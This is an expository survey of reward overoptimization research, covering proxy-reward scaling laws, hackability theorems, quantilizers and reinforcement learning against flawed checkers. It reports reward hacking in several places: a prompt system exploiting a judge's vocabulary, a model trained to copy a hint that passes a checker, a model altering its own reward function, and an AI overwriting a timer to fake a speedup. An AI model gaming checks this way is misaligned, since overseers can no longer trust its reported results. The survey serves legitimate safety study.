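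For some searches, a limit on size is easy to set but restricts behaviour very little. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) considers systems that improve by rewriting their own prompts, where a one-line edit can change the answers a great deal. In one production system it describes, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automatic judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects did not improve. The gold score stayed flat while the proxy score rose, a pattern that neither of Gao and colleagues' laws describes.

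### How much search the training data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data without finding a simple law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in their September 2026 paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their law, M is the number of pairwise comparisons in the proxy's training data, and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the original policy that the search may reach.

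They start from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and each has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p, and the policy has to choose among the relevant ones. The original policy knows nothing about gold scores. The new policy also sees which answer won each of the M comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain in gold score is at most

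σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

however the designer turns the comparisons into a proxy.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, by the budget and by the data. The budget bound uses a standard inequality, which states that if a search moves a distribution by K nats, the new average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f be t times an answer's gold score above the mean, for some positive t. Because the original policy's choices do not depend on gold scores, the old average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). So t times the gain is at most K + t²σ²/2, and the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K).

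The M comparisons in the data involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest-scoring of these 2pM answers, and the highest of N independent normal scores is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A slightly more careful version of this argument gives the second term in the bound.

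A designer can come close to the bound. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks those answers completely. For each prompt, the policy then draws at random up to e^K of the ranked answers relevant to that prompt and returns the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. When both the budget and the data are large, the gain is close to σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Because log √M is half of log M, this gain falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2.

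The useful divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the training data. With 1,000 comparisons relevant to each prompt (pM = 1,000), the data term is 7.6 nats and the maximum gain is 3.9σ. With a million, the data term is 14.5 nats and the maximum gain is 5.4σ. Doubling the 3.9σ gain would take about eight trillion relevant comparisons per prompt.

This sounds less bleak in terms of best-of-n, because the divergence is also logarithmic in n, so twice as many comparisons support about twice as many draws. Tests still do far better under the learning-theory bound given earlier, where each extra test multiplies the number of candidates a designer can safely search. A test applies to every candidate, whereas in this model a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. Real reward models generalize to answers similar to those they trained on, so this model may understate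 how much search their data can support.

Aouad and colleagues advise a divergence budget of about log(pM), warning that a larger one risks overoptimization. Their theorem doesn't establish that risk, because the upper bound levels off beyond log(1 + 2pM) without falling. In the construction that comes close to the bound, the proxy scores each answer by its expected gold score given the comparisons. A higher expected proxy score then always means a higher expected gold score, so a larger budget never lowers the expected gold score. It can fall only if the proxy gives high scores to answers without good evidence about their quality.

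Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron series as gold, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off to make 300,000 comparisons. To see how the peak gold score grows with M, they then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

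Among ten proxies of the smallest size, trained on M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A curve in √M accounted for 80.3%, and a straight line in M for 57.1%. The peak clearly grows much more slowly than the data. The square root is much harder to confirm, since a curve in log M accounted for 99.0%, and the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. When scaled to agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. The larger proxies favoured the square root by a statistically significant margin.

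The fit was slightly worse when Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed the outcome of 33.6% of the comparisons. With the noise, it explained 95% to 96% of the variation in the best-of-n runs, and the curve in log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. Results were similar when they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

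All these fits describe only the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues also plot the gold and proxy scores across the whole range of n, for 0.6-billion-parameter proxies trained on four amounts of data, but they fit their law only to the best gold score each proxy reached. The fits also use the gold model to choose n for each proxy, which a designer without a gold score could not do. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest proxy dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, and adding the same number of comparisons on the same prompts might have helped less.

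Their law is compatible with the best-of-n law, in which the peak height equals α/2 times the distance at which the peak occurs. If α stays the same and that distance grows in proportion to √(log M), so does the peak height.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly, making it more likely to give the answers people preferred and less likely to give the ones they rejected. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They varied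 how far each run could move from the starting model and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

Quality first improved and then declined as the divergence grew. In many runs it was best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law fitted the results with half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence. A parabola in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law, so these data are not enough to choose between the two laws.

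The smallest model did worst, overoptimizing almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. In these methods, though, the same network is both the searcher and an implied reward model, whose score for an answer depends on how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. A larger network improves both, so we can't tell from this result whether the improvement came from a better searcher or a better checker.

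Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to preference data that don't fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The training objective depends only on how likely the policy is to give the first answer relative to the second, so a policy that splits its answers evenly between those two scores the same as one that always gives the third, which nobody has judged. The preference data thus act as a checker with a large accepted set, which includes the policy that always gives the unjudged answer.

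### When the true score is itself a model

Gao, Aouad and Raychev used a neural network as the gold judge, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. They measured the gap between the proxy and that judge, but search can also widen the gap between the judge and what people want.

Suppose that an answer's real quality, the gold model's error and the proxy's further error are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The gold score is the sum of the first two, and the proxy score is the sum of all three. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 then gives, on average, a proxy score of 5.6, a gold score of 3.7 and a real quality of 1.9. An experimenter would report the gap of 1.9 between proxy and gold scores but miss the equal gap between gold score and real quality, because any mistake the proxy has learned from the gold model counts as correct.

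The gold model makes a mistake like this on Gao and colleagues' riddle. The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored "a sponge" at 0.48 and the pothole answer at 0.55. By the gold score, 30,000 draws did better than 10 on this prompt, though anybody who knows the riddle would disagree. A gold model can also score good answers too low. Heavy search produces answers unlike those the gold model was trained on, so part of a measured fall in gold score could come from good but unusual answers being scored too low.

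Raychev and colleagues' study shows how much can depend on the choice of gold model. They compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with quick judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often, but policies trained by the quick judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model, which has 32 billion parameters, also answers at once and is a Qwen3 model like the judges. It agreed with Reddit votes on only 79% of the story pairs held out from its training. A larger judge, also a Qwen3 model, preferred the policies trained by quick judges in 42 of 80 pairs of stories, which is little different from chance. Policies with high gold scores could also write monotonously. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a top-scoring policy began with the same line.

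A second judge is still useful for checking the gold model. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) counts a policy as "hacked" if its gold-model score rises while its GPT-4 rating falls. This can reveal errors that only the gold model makes, but not errors that both models make.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that a model's judgments are more consistent than human preferences, so experiments with a gold model may make learning a proxy look too easy. Aouad and colleagues' noisy comparisons address part of this, but their noise is random and tends to average out with more data. People also make the same mistake repeatedly. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human ratings to look as if it were grasping a ball. It fooled the people rating it, so human raters used in place of the gold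 model would have scored it as a success.

The true score can rise and then fall even when the gold judge isn't a model. Cobbe and colleagues graded answers to school mathematics problems against known solutions, and accuracy still fell once they drew more than 400 answers per problem. Gao and colleagues measured their fitted constants against a single gold model, so a designer would need to estimate them again for each proxy and task.

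## What theorems on imperfect objectives prove and assume

Gao and colleagues' fitted laws describe the proxies they measured. A theorem can cover every proxy of a certain kind, including ones nobody has built, but only where its assumptions hold. Several theorems about imperfect objectives have alarming conclusions, and how much these should worry a designer depends mostly on the assumptions. In these theorems, the proxy and gold scores are called the proxy reward and the true reward.

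### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each room at 1, but the proxy reward gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen.

If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, it has eight policies, and this proxy is unhackable. One policy can score higher than another on the proxy only by cleaning more of the two rewarded rooms, and the kitchen is worth no more to the owner than one of those rooms, so a higher score never leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the second.

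Now suppose the robot can also act at random. If it cleans the kitchen every day, its proxy reward is 0 and its true reward is 1. If it cleans the whole house one day in six, its average proxy reward is 1/3 and its average true reward is 1/2. The proxy was safe with the eight policies, but it ranks these two in the wrong order.

The proof that this always happens uses the same kind of mixture. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of the two plays the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Every other policy matches one such mixture in proxy reward and one in true reward. If those two mixtures differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, making the rewards hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the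 same for every policy, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically. In the cleaning example, the policy of cleaning only the kitchen matches the mixture with λ = 0 under the proxy and λ = 1/3 under the true reward, so the halfway mixture plays the best policy one day in six.

That argument needs a robot that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that depend only on the current state, using the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Their Theorem 1 applies to any set of policies that includes at least one policy together with every small change to its action probabilities. Policies whose proxy reward is within some small distance of the maximum form such a set, so considering only these policies does not avoid the problem. If the set of policies is finite, though,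 every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

The definition is so strict that a proxy can count as hackable even when maximizing it produces what the owner wants. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. A robot that maximizes this proxy cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants. The proxy is still hackable, because cleaning only the attic on 19 days out of 20 scores 0.95 and cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0.9, although the owner prefers the clean kitchen.

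The theorem therefore shows that a bad step exists somewhere among the policies, but not that a search would take one. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Some of the policy pairs the theorem counts hardly matter. For example, a robot that neglected the dishes but solved climate change would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, but no robot is likely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple policies with the same mismatch. A search might find these early, which would make the proxy look trustworthy, and then move away from them as it continued.

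### The point where a climbing search turns

Whether a search takes a bad step depends on the path it follows. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies that path in environments with finitely many states and actions. It represents each policy as a point, based on how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Together these points fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies.

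Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to a direction in the space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

With two states and two actions, the polytope is a flat polygon. As an invented example, let its corners be (−1, 2), (0, 2), (2.5, −3) and (−1, −3). The proxy reward at the point (x, y) is x and the true reward is x + y, so their directions are 45° apart. A search that starts at (0, 0) and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest goes through these points:

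| Point | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Sloping edge, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Corner, (2.5, −3) | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The search moves straight in the direction of the proxy until it reaches the edge. True reward must rise along this stretch because the angle between the two rewards is less than 90°. At the edge the search can't continue straight, so it moves along the edge towards the corner, which still raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

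In other polygons the true reward may keep rising after the first turn, or fall only after a later one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks as steepest ascent proceeds. Later segments of the path therefore point less in the proxy's direction, which makes a drop in true reward more likely. The researchers expect most training methods to roughly follow the steepest-ascent path.

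To see how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers true reward, the researchers generated thousands of small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. In each one they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy with less and less randomness in the policy. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward ended below its peak.

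That percentage depends on the choice of environments and on how far apart the blended rewards were, so it does not estimate how often a real checker would cause a drop. The experiments do show that a proxy can be hackable without causing a drop, since almost all of these proxies are hackable over the full set of stochastic policies, yet about four in five experiments had no drop.

### A stopping rule and what it costs

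The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the search's next stretch makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. True reward might therefore fall if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The proxy gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, so the designer should stop when

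proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy reward

The pseudocode in Karwowski and colleagues' paper reverses this inequality, so a program following it would stop immediately. In the polygon, θ is 45° and the proxy vector has length 1, so the limit is 0.71. The proxy gain per unit of distance is 1 on the first stretch and falls below the limit, to 0.45, along the edge. The rule therefore stops the search at (1, 0), where true reward is highest on the path.

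If θ is a correct upper bound, the rule guarantees that true reward never falls during the search. If the search's proxy gains also keep shrinking, the rule picks the point on the path with the best worst-case true reward. The rule prevented true reward from falling in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments.

But the rule has to guard against the worst possible true reward, so it can stop the search too early when the actual one is different. If the true reward in the polygon were x − y, it would also be 45° from the proxy, and the rule would again stop at (1, 0), with a true reward of 1, although going on to the corner would have given 5.5. In the experiments, the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the designer underestimates θ, the search can do as much damage as it would without the rule.

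Estimating θ therefore requires evidence that a fixed checker lacks. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it directly if an expert or someone else can judge the true reward with some effort. The rule also requires the frequency of each action in each state, which is hard to estimate in a large environment.

### How many bits a safe fixed objective needs

A known angle means the proxy is roughly right. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make a proxy safe for an agent of unlimited ability.

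In Marklund and colleagues' model, a true reward assigns a value to every possible outcome, such as the whole future record of a company's software. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The designer fixes a proxy reward without knowing the environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They measure the proxy's quality by how many bits of information it contains about the true reward. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of k bits, the proxy contains at most k bits of that information.

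They define catastrophe with two baselines:

- Contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences.
- Primordial value is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment and maximizes a reward chosen without such information.

They assume that contemporary value is much higher, and call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold v somewhere between the two. Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. Let a be the largest chance, averaged over environments, that an agent trying to bring about one particular outcome could succeed. Their Theorem 1 states that a proxy that keeps the agent at or above the threshold must contain at least

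(1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

bits. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, and grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a is there because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach.

They illustrate the proof with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and either attainable or not. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result 90% of the time. Here b is one in a million, and the part in brackets comes to about 17.5 bits. The proof sorts the outcomes at random into a million groups, of which only one will turn out to be attainable. Because the proxy has to work whichever group that is, it must contain 17.5 bits about each of them, or 17.5 million bits in all.

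Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about which outcomes are attainable. If the designer could wait until the attainable outcomes were known, specifying a safe one would take about 20 bits. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that agents should keep learning what people want while acting.

The total of 17.5 million bits is only about two megabytes, so whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. For a coding agent, the paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If a record takes a terabyte to write down but one record in a million is safe, the bracketed term is still about 17.5 bits. It would reach a terabyte only if roughly one record in 2^(8 trillion) were safe. That may be true if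 every possible string of meaningless data counts as a record, but a designer can rule out most of those strings at once.

Theorem 1 does not allow for such shortcuts, because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same reward, and a is now the chance of reaching a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would make little difference for the coding agent, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, and a stays the same.

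At the opposite extreme, a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable independently with a chance of one in a million. The agent can then reach some outcome in the cell 63% of the time, so the factor 1/a drops from a million to 1.6, and the lower bound from 17.5 million bits to about 28. Real environments must lie somewhere between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

The set of attainable results must also be independent of the true reward. This assumption is doubtful in a world that people have built to suit themselves, where good outcomes may be easier to reach than arbitrary ones.

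### Acting at random and pursuing an arbitrary goal

The theorem matters only if an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal does far worse than one acting at random. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a humanoid robot. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes the output of an untrained reward network might rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

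Suppose a robot can bring about a thousand outcomes, and only one of them, lying on the floor, is safe. 99% of its policies lead to the floor, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999 outcomes. A random policy is therefore safe 99% of the time, but a robot that exactly maximizes an arbitrary reward ends up on the floor only once in a thousand times. The difference arises because the chance that a random policy reaches an outcome is proportional to the number of policies that lead there, while exact maximization does not depend on that number.

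Most searches are somewhere in between. If the robot draws n policies at random and keeps the one with the highest arbitrary reward, it ends up on the floor about 95% of the time for n = 10, 63% for n = 100 and 10% for n = 1,000. Theorem 1 covers the extreme case, where the agent is certain to find the best policy. Real agents with limited knowledge may stop well short of that, and the theorem does not show how quickly they approach it. Marklund and colleagues also point out that today's systems are usually trained with early stopping and then run with fixed parameters, so they do not explicitly maximize anything once deployed.

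Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, have since called the baseline of an arbitrary goal "problematic" because it relies on non-obvious facts about the environment. Their own example illustrates this. An agent moves around a grid where reward is high near one square and low near another, and it starts near the good square because of earlier human work. An agent heading for an arbitrary square would collect some of the good reward on the way. With the discount they use, the first ten steps count for 65% of the total, so the agent's reward would depend on how far away that square was.

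The new definition replaces both baselines. Baseline value is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a sequence of states drawn, independently of what the designer wants, from the simplest distribution, meaning the one with the shortest program. In the grid, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 3.9 has lost half the difference, so it is 0.5-catastrophic under the definition.

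An example from the computer game Minecraft is meant to show that losing the whole difference would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Twelve characters of Python are enough to describe a uniform choice among all possible arrangements of a billion blocks. A world drawn that way would almost certainly contain nothing like the city the players had built, and other programs that short could hardly describe a city either. This gives a clearer standard for judging a bad result, but it is only a definition and does not show that any agent would do that badly.

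### Limited search with a weak proxy

Under the same broad model, limited optimization can be useful even if the proxy contains very little information, a result Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent maximizes expected proxy reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies. To do this, it multiplies each policy's probability in the mixture by e^(λ × expected proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a larger λ means stronger search.

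Theorem 3 states that for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information about the true reward, and a λ above zero, for which expected true reward is higher than at λ = 0. The proof uses a proxy equal to a tiny multiple η of the true reward plus independent random noise. At λ = 0, expected true reward grows with λ at a rate of η times the variance in true reward among the starting policies. Some small positive λ is therefore an improvement as long as the starting policies are not all equally good.

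The theorem supports the existence of a middle strength that is both safe and useful, but it doesn't establish how large λ can safely be, or whether a given proxy's errors are as harmless as independent noise. The gain may also be tiny. If η is 0.01 and the starting policies have a variance of 0.04, the initial rate of gain is 0.0004 per unit of λ. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a large benefit from a weak proxy.

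### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, gives a numerical limit on harm that does not depend on the proxy's errors. The designer starts with a distribution of actions that is safe enough to use as is, such as a model of what people ordinarily do. The quantilizer picks an action at random from the fraction q of that distribution with the highest proxy reward.

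Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as probable as before, and every other action gets probability zero. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so if harm is never negative, expected harm can grow by at most a factor of 1/q.

In the earlier example, one answer in 100,000 was an error that outscored every correct answer, and best of a million returned such an error almost every time. A quantilizer with q = 1% that samples from the same distribution returns one once in 1,000 times. If the errors were spread evenly over the proxy's ranking, the quantilizer would return them once in 100,000 times, the same rate as the original distribution.

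Best-of-n has a similar limit, since n draws can make an answer at most n times as probable. For both best of 100 and a quantilizer with q = 1%, the limit is a factor of 100. If proxy scores are normally distributed, best of 100 scores 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the quantilizer scores 2.67. The quantilizer's average is the highest possible under that limit because it gives the best-scoring answers as much probability as the limit allows.

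The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If its answers cause serious harm once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 1% could cause it once in ten. The 1/q factor also compounds over a series of decisions. An agent that applies q = 10% separately to each of ten steps could make some particular sequence 10^10 times as probable, so the limit works best when the agent applies it once to a whole plan. The limit also doesn't guarantee any benefit. If the proxy is useless, the limit on harm still holds, but the quantilizer does no better than the trusted distribution.

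### When the proxy correlates with the true reward

To guarantee a benefit, the designer has to assume something about the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under a reference policy, and derives its guarantee from this in a short calculation.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. The proxy can then be split into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error Z, which has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. A search can raise the average of Z by at most √χ², where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of (new probability / old probability − 1)² under the reference policy. Rearranging gives

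true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

A quantilizer that uses the reference policy as its trusted distribution has χ² = 1/q − 1. The table shows the guarantee when proxy scores are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.9. The last column shows the gain if the two rewards are also jointly normal.

| q | Greatest increase in harm | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
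|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 5 times | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 10 times | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 100 times | 2.67 | −1.9 | 2.40 |

The guaranteed gain rises and then falls as the search gets stronger, although the actual gain need not fall. At q = 1%, a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 could leave the designer worse off than the reference policy. Guaranteeing any improvement at that strength requires a correlation above about 0.96. The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, so it covers the case where the search favours exactly the answers that the proxy overrates.

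Chi-squared divergence is also much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare answers that become common. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a change that adds 0.02 nats of KL divergence adds about a million to χ².

The guarantee uses the true correlation, but a designer has only an estimate from a sample. Suppose a checker is exact except that it adds 100 standard deviations to one answer in 100,000. The true correlation is about 0.95, too low to guarantee an improvement at q = 1%. But a sample of 10,000 answers would usually include none with the error, so the designer would measure a correlation of exactly 1. At that value, the formula sets no limit on the search.

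## How reinforcement learning on a pass/fail checker shifts accepted answers

Unlike best-of-n or a quantilizer, reinforcement learning changes the generator. It can therefore change the share of accepted answers that are wrong, even though a pass/fail checker gives every accepted answer the same reward.

### Equal rewards and unequal growth

Moya and colleagues sort the possible answers into correct answers (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected answers (N). They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, so the probability of acceptance is p = p_G + p_H, and the share of accepted answers that are errors is q = p_H / p. Training maximizes p, regardless of how it divides between G and H.

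They model training as a smooth climb in which the model's parameters always move in the direction that raises p fastest. For each group, let s be the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The error share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The first term, the correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers, and negative when that change favours correct answers over errors. The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. Errors earn reward too, so they influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. A larger share therefore adds more to its own growth, as long as the three directions stay the same.

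A growing error share does not by itself make correct answers rarer. Their probability is p(1 − q), which falls only when

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

Suppose the checker accepts 90% of answers, and 75% of the accepted answers are wrong (the error share). If acceptance rises by one percentage point, correct answers become rarer when the error share rises by more than about 0.28 points. Moya and colleagues prove that training passes through a hackable pair of policies, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, exactly when, at some moment, acceptance is rising and the error share is rising fast enough to make correct answers rarer.

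### One correct answer, one error and one rejected answer

In the smallest case, each group has one answer. The model keeps a score θ for each answer and gives that answer with probability proportional to e^θ (softmax). The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the error share grows exactly when q is above one half. Whichever of the two accepted answers starts out more probable therefore becomes more probable relative to the other.

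Training updates an answer in proportion to how often the model gives it. Each accepted answer's score rises at a rate equal to its probability times 1 − p, where p is the total probability of accepted answers. More common accepted answers therefore gain score faster, although all accepted answers earn the same reward.

Moya and colleagues claim this growth only over a short interval, but in this example it continues to the limit. The scores of the correct answer and the error, θ_G and θ_H, increase at rates in the ratio e^θ_G to e^θ_H, so e^(−θ_G) − e^(−θ_H) stays constant. If the model starts with a 10% chance of the correct answer and a 15% chance of the error, and the scores start as the logarithms of these probabilities, the constant is 10 − 6.7, or 3.3. As acceptance approaches 100%, the error's score grows without limit while the correct answer's score can never exceed −log 3.3, so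 the error's probability approaches 100%.

| Acceptance | Correct | Accepted error | Error share | Error share if the start is 15% correct, 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 18.0% | 32.0% | 64% | 36% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 67.8% | 75% | 25% |
| 99% | 11.7% | 87.3% | 88% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 4.5% | 95.4% | 96% | 4% |

When training starts with 10% correct answers and 15% errors, the share of correct answers rises to a peak of about 23%, when acceptance is about 81%, and then declines. Stopping at 90% acceptance would leave more than twice as many correct answers as before training, but more than four times as many errors. Starting instead with 15% correct answers and 10% errors leads to nearly all correct answers, although acceptance follows exactly the same curve.

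The takeover is slow in this model because training changes every score less as acceptance nears 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% acceptance takes about seven times as long as reaching 99%.

When each group contains several answers and each answer has its own score, training moves all the probability to the accepted answer that was most probable at the start, whatever the group totals. In the earlier example, random sampling was as likely to return the one error as the eight correct answers combined, so training would move all the probability to the error. But real language models do not keep a separate score for every answer. Their parameters affect many answers at once, so the probabilities of eight wordings of one correct solution would probably rise together.

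### Shared parameters and a small language model

Moya and colleagues also studied a policy whose answers share parameters, using eight prompts, each with 16 answers from each group. Four numbers describe each answer, and training adjusts four weights on them. At the start, the checker accepts two thirds of the answers, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 4q, so the error share grows if it starts above 25% rather than 50%.

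The results match. Correctness fell throughout when the initial error share was 50%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and kept rising when it was 10%.

Rejected answers also matter, even though they earn no reward. Moya and colleagues kept the accepted answers and the 30% starting share fixed and changed only the rejected answers' features. When the rejected answers resembled correct ones, the leakage was +1 and correctness soon began to fall. When they resembled errors, the leakage was −3, which puts the initial threshold at 75%, and correctness rose throughout. Training raises acceptance partly by moving the model away from whatever the checker rejects. On a hard task, most rejected answers may be honest attempts with small mistakes, so this could also move the model away from correct solutions.

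They then trained Qwen2, a language model with half a billion parameters, to replace each of six digits with two others according to a given rule. The checker tested only the last two of the resulting twelve digits. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected examples, then ran twenty rounds of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

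During reinforcement learning, acceptance on new prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern was the same with a second mixture of examples, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. In both cases, errors already made up most accepted answers before reinforcement learning began (56% and 61%), so these runs do not show what happens when a language model starts with few errors. Moya and colleagues had also taught the model the error on purpose.

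### Errors the model never tries

That second point leads to the objection that a flaw in the checker is harmless as long as the model never gives the wrong answers it accepts. In the three-answer example, an error with zero probability never gains any. Real training works from samples, so it can't reinforce an error the model never gives, and a rare enough error may never turn up in a whole run.

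In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. He argues that training need not produce such agents, because reward only strengthens whatever computation led to it. In a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he distinguishes pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function, from finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program. People call both reward hacking, but he considers nearly everything observed so far to be the second kind. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which the language model Claude, after training that gradually nudged it towards altering its own reward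 function, did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

Accepted errors are unintended solutions, so Turner's argument gives no reason to expect few of them. Moya and colleagues' equations also make no assumption about motive. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart. One reader of the later post mentioned an AI that was told to make a function run faster and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments, that a model could not come to seek reward because it would not know about reward early in training. Language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning starts. Their pretraining text presumably also describes ways to cheat a test, which weakens the objection that they would never try one.

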